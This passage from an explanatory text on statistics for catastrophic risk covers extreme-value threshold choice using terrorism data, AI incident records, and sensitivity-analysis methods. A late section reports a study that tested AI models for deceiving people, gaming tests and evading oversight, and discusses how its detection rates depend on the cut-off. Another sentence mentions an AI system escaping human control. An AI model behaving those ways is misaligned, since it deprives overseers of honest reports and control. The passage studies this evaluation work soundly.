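Two plots can help. If the distribution fits above *u*, it also fits above any higher threshold *v*, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(*v* − *u*). A parameter-stability plot shows the estimated ξ at a series of thresholds, and it should be flat from the right starting point onwards. A mean-excess plot shows by how much, on average, the events above *v* exceed *v*. For ξ below 1, this should follow a straight line:

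$$e(v) = \frac{\sigma + \xi\,(v-u)}{1-\xi}$$

The usual advice is to choose the lowest threshold above which the plot looks flat or straight. But the points furthest to the right are based on only a few events, so it is hard to tell a real bend there from chance variation.

### How surprising was September 2001?

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses a count of 2,749 deaths for the attack on New York on 11 September 2001. The next deadliest attack in its data, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people. Clauset and Woodard estimated how likely it was that a record of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 would include at least one as large as the September 2001 attack.

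Clauset and Woodard left the September 11 attacks out of the data and fitted a power law to the tail of the rest. They started the tail at 10 deaths, the threshold that minimised the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. To measure the uncertainty, they resampled the data at random thousands of times and refitted the tail to each sample. They also tried two other curves that become steeper further out.

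| Tail model | Tail threshold | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 10 deaths | 29.9% | 20.3 to 40.5% |
| Power law | chosen afresh in each redraw | 34.7% | 18.2 to 66.9% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 18.7% | 11.5 to 27.2% |
| Log-normal | 10 deaths | 11.2% | 6.3 to 17.2% |

The power law's interval became more than twice as wide when the threshold could vary. In 15% of the redraws, the best-fitting threshold was 4 or 5 deaths, which gave a much heavier tail. Clauset and Woodard concluded from the overall range of 11 to 35% that the attack was not a statistical outlier. They would have called it unlikely if the chance had been negligible, for instance below 1%.

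The journal printed several replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same attacks, again without September 2001, at different thresholds:

| Tail threshold | Attacks above it | Shape ξ | Chance of such an attack | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
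| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% | 3.1 to 18.3% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0 to 7.1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 | 0 to 0.2% |

The first two rows are easy to reproduce. At a threshold of 10, σ is 9.47, so the chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is

$$\left(1 + \frac{0.56 \times 2739}{9.47}\right)^{-1/0.56} \approx 0.00011$$

With 853 attacks in the tail, the chance that at least one kills 2,749 or more people is about 9%. At a threshold of 50, σ is 40.98 and the formula gives almost the same chance per attack, 0.00009, but only 102 attacks killed more than 50 people, so the total chance is about 1%. At a threshold of 100, the negative ξ implies that no attack can kill many more than 3,000 people, and 2,749 deaths is so close to this limit that the chance is practically zero.

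The computer's rule supports a threshold of 10, although that result is for a power law. Reich and Porter's mean-excess plot suggests that 10 is too low for their distribution and that 100 is clearly high enough. The fitted curves also match the largest attacks better at thresholds of 50 and 100 than at 10. The estimated shape changes with the threshold too. Its 90% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.63 at a threshold of 10 and from −0.45 to 0.25 at 100, with no overlap.

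Of the 853 attacks that killed more than 10 people, 88% killed no more than 50. Reich and Porter doubt that we can learn much about September 2001 from these smaller attacks. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms bring most of the rain but tropical storms bring most of the extremes. They regard a high threshold as the conservative choice because it reduces bias, though it increases variance. That is conservative in the statistical sense, but for someone who has to prepare for large attacks, a high threshold is the less cautious choice because it puts the estimated probability of such attacks near zero.

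The extra variance also doesn't show up in the estimated chance of a huge attack. The interval for that chance is narrowest at the threshold with the fewest data, because resampling the 33 attacks above it, none of which killed many more than 500 people, mostly produces samples that also suggest a thin tail.

Leaving out the September 2001 attack also makes much more difference at the high threshold. Based on the fitted values, attacks with more than 100 deaths exceed that threshold by about 95 deaths on average, and including the 2001 attack would raise this to about 170. For attacks with more than 10 deaths, the average excess would rise only from 22 to 25. Excluding the attack makes sense when asking whether the rest of the record would have led anyone to expect it, but less sense in a forecast, and Clauset and Woodard include it in theirs.

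### Why the power law was steadier

Reich and Porter also refitted the power law at different thresholds and found that its results changed far less. A power law is a generalised Pareto distribution with σ fixed at *u*ξ, so it has only one number to estimate. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line, so fitting can change its slope but can't make it curve downwards. The stability of its results is therefore weak evidence that the tail is a power law. At all three thresholds, the data favoured a σ larger than *u*ξ.

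In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answered that raising the threshold shrinks the sample, which makes a flexible curve more likely to fit noise. A simple curve reduces this risk somewhat. They also gave priority to the power law because it was the only candidate with a proposed mechanism for producing such a pattern of attack sizes, although nobody had established which mechanism, if any, was right.

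The fear of overfitting is reasonable with 33 attacks, but less so with 102, where the estimate had already fallen to 1%. The underlying disagreement is about whether the same process produces attacks that kill 15 people and attacks that kill 3,000. If it does, the 853 attacks are good evidence about the largest ones, and discarding most of them is wasteful. Clauset and Woodard took the smoothness of the overall distribution as a sign that the process is the same. The attack data are not enough to settle this, because the two views differ most about sizes at which there is only one observation.

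Mohler (2013) found a weakness in the rule used to choose the threshold. Far out in the tail, the fitted and observed chances of a larger event are both close to zero, so the gap between them is small even if one is ten times the other. The rule can therefore lead to a threshold above which the power law fits the medium-sized attacks well and the largest ones badly. For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of an event as large as September 2001 at 37%. When Mohler fitted a separate power law to the tail starting at 80 deaths, which contained 43 attacks, the chance fell to about 4%.

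Mohler concedes that 40 to 50 attacks may be too few. He also picked 80 by looking at the plot, which makes the statistical test that favours his version (*p* = 0.07) less convincing than if he had fixed the threshold beforehand. His other check needs no threshold. Under Clauset and Woodard's power law, there is a 5% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills more than 37,000. Anyone who thinks knives and guns can't kill that many people at once has reason to doubt the curve, or at least that it applies to every weapon.

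Researchers can test the procedure on simulated data for which the right answer is known. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated 1,000 data sets from each of three known distributions and checked how often the 90% intervals contained the true chance of a catastrophic event, first with the threshold fixed at 10 and then with it chosen by computer. The intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time in four of the six cases, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One of those two cases used the fixed threshold. The other used a computer-chosen threshold on data from a generalised Pareto distribution, where the procedure tended to start the tail too low and make it too heavy.

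The number of attacks can affect a forecast more than the choice of tail model. Clauset and Woodard's estimates of the chance of an attack at least as deadly as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021 range from 4% to 94%. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, their three tail models give chances between 19% and 46%. Under the power law alone, going from 400 attacks a year to 10,000 raises the chance from 12% to 94%.

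### Tails without a finite average

Some disasters have tails so heavy that the fitted ξ exceeds 1, which makes the expected loss infinite. For the nuclear losses described earlier, the exponent of about 0.7 corresponds to a ξ of about 1.4. The analyst then needs to cap the losses as well as choose the threshold *u* where the tail begins, and the expected loss depends on the cap, as in the model of threshold crossings. If the chance of exceeding *x* falls as $x^{-0.7}$ above *u*, the average loss in the tail is 24*u* when losses are capped at 1,000*u* and 208*u* when they are capped at a million times *u*.

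The number of people alive limits how many a disaster can kill. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb used this limit in their work on wars (2016) and pandemics (2020), both of which have extremely heavy tails. Their estimate of the mean death toll for wars was well above the mean of recorded wars, because the record of a heavy-tailed process usually lacks the rare events that contribute most to the mean. Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether the risk is falling. Clauset (2018) studied wars between states and concluded that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last at least another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

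### What AI incident records can support

An analyst needs events above the threshold to fit a tail, but no AI incidents of catastrophic size are on record, only smaller ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

The series on self-driving vehicles contains 75 incidents from 2014 to early 2025. On its severity scale, 33 were negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. A tail threshold at "substantial" would leave three events in the tail. The ratings also measure something closer to political importance than to injury. Two well-known fatal crashes were not rated severe, and one of the three substantial incidents is a set of allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

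The record is also incomplete. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. Over the period both sources cover, the state registered up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The two series are barely correlated (*r* = 0.12). If journalists skip minor collisions more often than serious ones, large events make up too much of the record, and a tail fitted to it looks heavier than it is.

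Abraham and colleagues sort months into phases borrowed from the study of epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to how far the number of incidents lies from its average and whether it is rising. They don't fit a tail, so their cut-offs only separate phases, but they show how much the classification depends on the upper one. When they raised it in steps from 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations above the average, nothing changed until the last step, when 26 months, or 20% of the series, switched from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated". The share of months without any incident (57%) and the latest month's label, "rapid expansion", stayed the same throughout.

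The jump has a simple explanation. The series averages 0.62 incidents a month with a variance of 0.75, so a month with exactly one incident lies 0.44 standard deviations above the average. A cut-off of 0.4 counts such a month as high and a cut-off of 0.5 does not, and there is nothing in between to soften the change. (The paper gives its cut-off as 0.3 standard deviations, but its published count of 13 unmitigated months matches the result for 0.5.)

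Abraham and colleagues also divided a separate series of 296 deepfake incidents into three stretches of time, and found a lasting shift from a dormant phase to an endemic one in March 2022. The result held for every cut-off between −0.05 and 0.43 standard deviations, but those are the average levels of the first and last stretches, so any cut-off between them was bound to separate the two. They describe the shift as irreversible, yet when they divided the series into five stretches, the last one, from February to September 2025, averaged only 0.05, below their chosen cut-off of 0.14. The adjusted level fell even though the number of incidents was at its highest in those months, because it is measured against the availability of deepfake software, which they estimate from the popularity of eight programs on the code-sharing site GitHub.

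Better incident data would help with harms that come in many sizes, such as fraud. It would help less with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. A thousand car accidents and fake videos are little evidence about the risk of either, for the reason Reich and Porter give about thunderstorms. The terrorism record looks closer to that of fraud, but Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size. If AI made such attacks easier to carry out, a tail fitted to attacks from 1968–2007 would understate the danger, whatever threshold was used.

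### Imagined scenarios in place of data

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), proposes to fill the gap with imagined events. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, then insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The groups repeat this with new stories and publish a running total. The method is modelled on a programme in which the US government asks insurers what they would lose if, for example, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In one of the paper's own stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway.

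The authors combine the answers using a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the usual sum for expected harm, except that each scenario's harm is multiplied by its yearly frequency instead of its probability.

An analyst who uses only past events leaves out the ones underwriters imagine and, if the underwriters are roughly right, underestimates the loss. The paper shows this formally, which is a good reason to write scenarios. It also predicts that writing them will calm exaggerated fears, because people have to assign a probability to each vivid story.

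This calculation has no tail threshold and no fitted tail. It includes large losses only through the scenarios people have written and the numbers underwriters assign to them. Suppose that 20 scenarios each have a yearly chance of 0.1% and a cost of $10 billion. Together they add $0.2 billion a year to the expected loss. One more scenario, with a yearly chance of 0.01% and a cost of $10 trillion, adds $1 billion. The total therefore depends mostly on whether anyone wrote that last scenario and whether the underwriters gave it a chance of 0.01% or 0.001%, which their experience cannot settle.

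Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by the underwriters but assume that errors in estimated losses average out to zero. If all underwriters err in the same direction, further rounds will not correct them. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates cannot be checked against reality without a real catastrophe.

They also assume that the average loss is finite, which excludes tails like that of the nuclear losses. They further assume that a single generating function yields all the moments of the loss distribution (the averages of the loss, its square, its cube and so on). Strictly, this rules out every power law, because the higher moments of a power law are infinite.

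## Which methods show what a conclusion depends on?

Most modellers test a conclusion by changing one input at a time. They set every input to a best guess, move one to the bottom and then the top of its range, record the results, and reset it before changing the next.

The earlier model with a fixed loss is a small test case. Its expected penalty is $Y = K e^{-T}$, where *K* is the size of the loss and *T* is the trigger threshold. The analyst's best guesses are *K* = 100 and *T* = 4, but *K* could range from 50 to 150 and *T* from 3 to 5.

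| Inputs | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Best guesses | 1.83 |
| *T* = 3 | 4.98 |
| *T* = 5 | 0.67 |
| *K* = 150 | 2.75 |
| *K* = 50 | 0.92 |

This takes five runs, and the results are easy to interpret because only one input changes each time. They correctly show that *T* matters more than *K* over these ranges. But the worst case in the table is 4.98, while combining *K* = 150 with *T* = 3 gives 7.47. If every value in each range is equally likely, 5.4% of combinations exceed 4.98.

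The table doesn't show them because the two inputs interact, meaning the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Raising *K* from 100 to 150 adds 0.92 when *T* is 4 but 2.49 when *T* is 3.

### How much of the input space goes unexplored

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument against the method. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube, and the best guesses are at its centre. Moving one input to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All the runs therefore lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which takes up about half of its volume. For an even number of inputs *d*, the share is

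$$\frac{(\pi/4)^{d/2}}{(d/2)!}$$

With ten inputs, the share is 0.25%. Even this overstates the coverage, because the runs lie only on the lines that cross at the centre. They test none of the ten-dimensional cube's 1,024 corners.

Changing one input at a time can't reveal interactions, because it never moves two inputs together, and both multiplied terms and trigger thresholds produce interactions. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, the method finds all of them, however many there are. Leaving some of the input space unexplored therefore isn't an error in itself, and a thousand random points don't fill a ten-dimensional cube either.

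For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) collected the 20 most cited articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in each of 19 fields. After removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, they had 280. Of these, 34% changed one input at a time, 41% used a global method (one that varies inputs together or repeats the test across the input space), and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. According to the abstract, 42% fail to explore the input space properly. That figure probably leaves out the unclear cases, because the 2017 preprint divides the analyses into 42% one-at-a-time and 58% global.

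Changing one input at a time is safe for linear models, but only about 7% of the models reviewed were clearly linear. Another 61% were clearly nonlinear, and the reviewers couldn't tell for the remaining 32%. The review shows that readers often can't rely on the published test, but it doesn't show how many conclusions would have changed under a better method, so the word "false" in its title overstates the evidence.

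The reviewers found that studies in medicine and economics often used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the overall range of results and varied one input at a time to test each input's importance. The simulation had already varied all the inputs together, so plotting its results against each input would have given a better ranking without new runs.

Modellers avoid global methods partly for practical reasons. Changing many inputs at once is more likely to crash a model, which is inconvenient but helps find bugs. Saltelli and colleagues also cite the economist Edward Leamer, who thought that modellers avoid these methods because the results show too openly how uncertain the conclusions are. A client may not want to see a range that runs from large gains to large losses.

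### Screening many inputs

Morris screening, named after the statistician Max Morris, keeps the one-at-a-time step but repeats it from many starting points. The computer picks a random point in the input space and moves one input by a fixed step Δ. It then moves a second input without putting the first one back, and continues until every input has moved once. Each move gives an *elementary effect*:

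$$EE_i = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_d) - f(x_1,\dots,x_d)}{\Delta}$$

A path through *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 runs, so ten paths through a model with 20 inputs take 210 runs. The analyst then averages the absolute effects of each input to show how much it matters overall, since positive and negative effects could otherwise cancel. The standard deviation of the input's effects shows how much those effects vary with the starting point.

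In the test case, moving *T* by half its range changes the penalty by 1.99 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The same step in *K* changes it by 1.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.60. At any given *T*, the penalty is proportional to *K*, so the spread in the effects of *K* must come from its interaction with *T*. The spread for *T* comes partly from this interaction and partly from the curvature of $e^{-T}$, and the standard deviation can't separate the two.

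In the PAGE-ICE climate model, lowering the threshold raised the cost of CO2 enormously, while raising the threshold made almost no difference. Morris screening would have been useful here because it repeats such changes from many starting points, which shows whether a jump like this occurs only with one set of default values.

### Dividing up the variance

A Sobol index states how much of an output's variance comes from one input. The *first-order* index of input $X_i$ is

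$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$E[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average output when $X_i$ is fixed at one value and everything else varies. The numerator measures how much that average moves as $X_i$ changes. If the inputs are independent, $S_i$ is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the true value of $X_i$ were known, so $S_i$ helps in deciding which input to study next.

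The *total effect* includes the interactions:

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all inputs except $X_i$, so the total effect is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every input except $X_i$ were known. Modelers can safely fix an input at one value if its total effect is close to zero. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify this, because the input may still affect the output in combination with others.

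For most models, a computer has to estimate both indices:

1. Draw two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, with *N* rows each.
2. For each input, make a copy of A in which that input's column comes from B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the copies, which takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs.
4. Compare the results row by row. A and a copy differ in only one input, so half the average squared difference between their results estimates the numerator of the total effect. B and the same copy have only that input in common, so the covariance of their results estimates the numerator of the first-order index.

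With ten inputs and *N* = 1,000, this means 12,000 runs, compared with 21 for changing one input at a time.

The test case can be calculated by hand. *K* has a mean of 100 and a variance of 833.3. For *T* between 3 and 5, $e^{-T}$ has a mean of 0.02152 and a variance of 0.000145.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *T* alone | $100^2 \times 0.000145$ | 1.450 | 0.74 |
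| *K* alone | $0.02152^2 \times 833.3$ | 0.386 | 0.20 |
| Interaction | $833.3 \times 0.000145$ | 0.121 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 1.957 | 1.00 |

The total effects are 0.80 for *T* and 0.26 for *K*. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

An analyst who wants to know where the uncertainty comes from can conclude that finding the threshold is worth far more than measuring the loss. But this conclusion depends on the chosen ranges, as the threshold's rank in PAGE probably did:

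| Range of *T* | Range of *K* | Share of *T* | Share of *K* | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 5 | 50 to 150 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 50 to 150 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 to 5 | 10 to 190 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 10 to 190 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

Every row uses the same formula and best guesses, yet the first and last rows rank the inputs in opposite orders. The ranges are assumptions too, and must also be justified. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust ranges until the output looks acceptable, and that in regulatory disputes, the regulated side tends to overstate uncertainty while regulators tend to understate it.

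The shares also depend on the scale of the output. An analyst who reports the penalty's order of magnitude works with its logarithm, ln *K* − *T*, in which the effects of the inputs add. The interaction disappears, and the shares become 0.78 for *T* and 0.22 for *K*.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. If systems with low thresholds tend to cause large losses, the worst combinations occur more often than they would if each input were drawn separately, and the variance no longer divides into distinct shares for each input and their interactions.

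### When variance is the wrong measure

Variance can be a poor measure of catastrophic risk. If the tail of the loss distribution has a shape parameter ξ of 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite, so Sobol indices, which divide the variance among a model's inputs, are undefined. A simulation still produces values for them, but these depend on the few largest losses drawn and may be quite different in the next simulation.

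Even when a loss has finite variance, the input that contributes most to that variance may not be the one that determines whether a catastrophe occurs. For example, ordinary damage might be 0 or 20 with equal probability, while a hidden weakness, which has a 1% chance of existing, adds 60 to the loss. A total loss of 50 or more counts as a catastrophe.

| Measure of influence | Ordinary damage | Hidden weakness |
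| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the variance of the loss | 74% | 26% |
| Average shift in the whole distribution (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Share of the variance of "catastrophe or not" | 0% | 100% |

The second row is a *moment-independent* measure, which uses the whole distribution of the output instead of its variance. Saltelli and colleagues describe an active line of research on such measures. A common one compares the density of the output, $f_Y$, with its density once an input is known, and averages the difference:

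$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[\int \left|f_Y(y) - f_{Y\mid X_i}(y)\right| dy\right]$$

For a loss that takes only a few values, a sum replaces the integral. This measure works even if the variance is infinite, but it depends only on how much probability moves, not how far. Moving 1% of the probability from a loss of 10 to a loss of 11 changes it as much as moving that 1% to a loss of 10 million. In the example, it gives the hidden weakness even less importance than the variance does.

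The method in the third row directly measures how much each input affects whether a catastrophe occurs. The analyst replaces the loss with an output that is 1 if the loss reaches the outcome threshold and 0 otherwise, then calculates Sobol indices for that output. The average of this output is the exceedance probability.

The same change makes a large difference to the first test case. About 12% of the combinations of *K* and *T* give an expected penalty above 4. When the output is whether the penalty exceeds 4, the first-order shares are 0.42 for *T* and 0.11 for *K*, and the interaction's share rises from 0.06 to 0.47. A penalty this large requires both a low threshold and a fairly large loss.

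A simpler version, Monte Carlo filtering, sorts the runs into those above and below the line and compares the two groups' inputs. Here, every run above 4 has *T* below 3.63 and *K* above 80.

None of these measures helps if the simulation never reaches the catastrophe. If one combination of inputs in 10,000 crosses the trigger threshold, a simulation of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never drawing one that does. Every input then appears to have no influence on whether a catastrophe happens. The analyst has to sample the dangerous region more often and correct the averages for the oversampling, which requires some idea of where that region is.

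### Sweeping a cut-off

Outcome and decision thresholds have no true values to draw from a distribution, but an analyst can still vary them. In a threshold sweep, the analyst recomputes the result over a range of cut-offs and reports where the conclusion changes.

*ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) presents software that shows how results depend on cut-offs in qualitative comparative analysis, a social science method that looks for combinations of conditions sufficient for an outcome. Researchers first have to turn measurements into yes or no, for instance by deciding whether "high" customer satisfaction starts at 7 or 8 on a ten-point scale. Moving that cut-off reclassifies cases and can change which combinations appear sufficient. According to Toyoda, researchers usually report one setting, and existing tools mostly check how far a cut-off can move before the original solution changes. The new software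 runs the analysis across the whole range of cut-offs, varying one at a time or several together, and Toyoda treats a change in the result as a finding instead of a flaw.

The local check can mislead when the plausible range is wide. In the earlier choice between two policies, A halved ordinary harm and B cut the chance of crossing the threshold by a quarter. An analyst who favours *T* = 4.5 and tries values from 4.3 to 4.7 finds A better every time, but a sweep from 3 to 5 shows that B is better below 3.91. The sweep's steps must also be small enough to locate sudden changes like the one in the series on self-driving vehicles.

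When a model is simple, the analyst can solve for the value at which the decision changes, known as the *break-even* value. Policy A saves 0.5 a year and policy B saves a quarter of the expected penalty, so they tie when

$$K e^{-T} = 2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T = \ln(K/2)$$

The break-even threshold is 3.22 if *K* is 50, 3.91 if *K* is 100 and 4.32 if *K* is 150. An expert who can't put a probability on every value of *T* may still be able to judge whether *T* is likely to be below 3.91. But a single break-even value holds only for the chosen values of the other inputs, so it has the same weakness as changing one input at a time. The formula avoids this because it gives the break-even value of *T* for every value of *K*.

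B is better than A in only 43% of the combinations, but it saves slightly more on average. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether we count the combinations in which each one is better or compare their average savings.

### Making the form of the model an input

The choice between adding and multiplying can also be treated as an input with two possible values. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), which sets out a checklist for auditing models used in policy, recommends a similar approach, in which the modeller includes the scenario as a variable in a single sensitivity analysis instead of repeating the analysis for each scenario. The paper cites the Stern Review as a case where neither the authors nor their critics carried out a rigorous analysis of this kind.

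In the river town, the doubts about where the levee fails and how a failure affects the damage make two such switches. Expected yearly damage in the four cases was:

| | Loss is added | Damage is multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levee holds to 5.5 metres | €0.68 million | €0.68 million |
| Levee fails at 4.5 metres | €2.68 million | €1.18 million |

Someone who starts in the top left cell and changes one thing at a time will conclude that the form of the model makes no difference. If the positions of each switch are equally likely, the height accounts for 58% of the variance, the form for 21% and their interaction for another 21%. The total effect of the form, including the interaction, is therefore 42%.

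Assigning equal probabilities to different model forms is hard to justify, and the average of the four results, about €1.3 million, matches none of them. It is better to publish all four results and use the shares only to show which uncertainty matters most.

*Multiverse analysis* extends this to every choice that a reasonable analyst could have made differently. It runs all the combinations and reports all the conclusions. For the town, three outcome thresholds give these yearly chances of a catastrophe:

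| Outcome threshold | Holds to 5.5 metres | Fails at 4.5 metres, loss added | Fails at 4.5 metres, damage multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €5 million | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| €20 million | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| €50 million | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The first column of results represents two versions, because the form makes no difference there, so the table covers 12. The region pays for a higher levee if the chance is above 1%, which it is in 7 of the 12. That count depends on which thresholds are included. Adding one of €100 million would change it to 8 of 16 without any new knowledge about the river, so 7 of 12 shouldn't be read as a 58% probability that the levee is justified. The pattern is more useful than the count. With a threshold of €5 million, the town always gets its levee. At €20 million, the result depends on where the old levee fails, and at €50 million it also depends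 on how a failure causes damage.

When there are too many combinations for a table, an analyst can use *scenario discovery* to find a simple description of the bad ones. The analyst runs the model thousands of times, marks the runs with an unacceptable result, and has an algorithm search for ranges of a few inputs that contain most of the marked runs and few others. In the test case with *K* and *T*, where a bad result is a penalty above 4, one such description is "*T* below 3.4 and *K* above 100". It covers 10% of all combinations. Of the combinations it covers, 91% are bad, and these make up 76% of all the bad ones. This gives an official specific conditions to investigate without anyone having to say how likely they are. The method needs its own cut-off for what counts as unacceptable, though, and a different cut-off would produce a different description.

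### A model study: ranking countries by technology

Researchers who build composite indicators, such as rankings of countries by technology or governance, face most of these choices at once. They decide which indicators to include, how to put them on a common scale, how to weight them, and whether to add or multiply them. KEI (2005), a report from a European project on indicators of the knowledge economy, goes through the steps of an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. Saisana and colleagues had objected that such rankings look certain although building them involves many uncertain choices. To address this, a later KEI report builds the index in many different ways, then computes first-order and total Sobol indices for the countries' scores and ranks.

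In an invented example, one country scores 0.9 for research and 0.3 for schooling on a scale from 0 to 1, and another scores 0.6 and 0.55. If both indicators have equal weight, the first country is ahead when the index is an ordinary average (0.60 to 0.575), but behind when it is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores (0.52 to 0.57). Expert opinions on the weight of research are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The analyst repeatedly draws a weight and a method at random and works out which country is ahead each time.

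The first country is ahead in 61% of the draws that use the average and 25% of those that use the geometric mean, or 43% overall. The weight explains 63% of the variance in which country is ahead, the method explains 13%, and their interaction explains 24%. Agreeing on the weight would therefore be more useful here than debating whether to add or multiply, but it wouldn't always be enough, because the order depends on the method when the weight is between 0.45 and 0.60.

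The output of this analysis is the order of two countries rather than their scores, which makes it a good model for work on risk. A risk analysis should use as its output whatever result the decision depends on, such as a ranking of options or whether a probability exceeds 1%.

An indicator's influence on a composite score depends on how much its values vary, as well as on its weight. Suppose two uncorrelated indicators have equal weight and evenly spread values, but one ranges from 10 to 90 across countries and the other only from 45 to 55. The first then accounts for over 98% of the variance in their average. Similarly, when an analyst adds severity scores, a type of harm that gets nearly the same score for every risk can have little effect on the differences between the totals.

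### Stable rankings, unstable levels

In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) placed 11 openly available AI models in 1,052 invented situations that might tempt a model to deceive people, game a test or evade oversight. A separate AI model checked the answers and the reasoning behind them against a list of warning signs written for each situation. Each situation's score is the weighted share of its warning signs that appeared. A score above 0.3 counts as a detection, and the detection rate is the share of situations with a detection.

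The researchers repeated the calculation with cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5:

| Cut-off | glm-5 | glm-4.7 | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 14.5% | 70.5% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 51.3% | 49.7% |

The rate for glm-5 falls to about a seventeenth of its first value, but the order of the 11 models hardly changes. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, is above 0.95 for every pair of cut-offs.

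This is good evidence that glm-5 showed fewer warning signs than glm-4.7, but the size of the difference depends on the cut-off. glm-4.7's rate is about twice glm-5's at the lowest cut-off, five times at 0.3 and 18 times at 0.5. A rule barring models with rates above 20% would bar all 11 at a cut-off of 0.1 but allow glm-5 at 0.3. Kumarage and colleagues found no natural gap in the scores at which to set a cut-off, and they call the choice "inherently normative".

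Some of the levels are also doubtful because two of the paper's figures seem inconsistent. The paper reports that glm-5 showed at least one warning sign in only 25.8% of situations, but that 48.2% of situations scored above 0.1, which should require at least one sign. The two figures may come from different checklists.

Rank correlation can also stay high when neighbouring models swap places. With 11 models, five separate pairs of neighbours could swap and the correlation would still be above 0.95. Kumarage and colleagues write that Qwen3-235B has the highest rate at every cut-off, but by their own figures glm-4.7 is higher at cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.5.

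One model stays above another at every cut-off only if it is at least as likely to exceed every score. The same condition applied to severity scores. The curves for glm-5 and glm-4.7 are far apart, but those for glm-4.7 and Qwen3-235B cross. The savings from policies A and B also cross. Jackson and colleagues count it as a good sign when two models of a risk rank the same countermeasures in the same order. Because curves can cross, it is also worth checking whether any two of those countermeasures are close.

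Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, found the same weakness in rankings of AI models by average score on ten public benchmarks. One test is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of a benchmark's tasks or datasets whose removal would reverse the order of two models. Oh calls a comparison fragile if this share is 20% or less, if the winner is ahead on no more than 60% of the tasks, or if its lead is small compared with how much the lead varies from task to task. More than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these tests. On a benchmark with 57 subjects, failures were most common among the ten best models and became rarer as weaker models were added. A ranking can therefore be stable overall but unreliable among the top models, which are the ones people use it to choose between.

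These three tests have their own cut-offs. Oh varied each cut-off and found that the share of fragile comparisons on that benchmark stayed above 30%. His conclusion that fragility is common therefore holds across the cut-offs he tried, although the exact percentage changes with them.

### What stays outside the model

Every method described here recomputes an existing model. Saltelli and colleagues point out that uncertainty in an assumption goes unexplored unless the analysis varies it. If the river town's planner had forgotten the dam upstream, giving her other two pathways ranges, calculating their Sobol indices and sweeping every cut-off would not have revealed the omission. The shares of variance would still add up to 100%, because they divide only the variance that the model produces, and the model would not include the dam.

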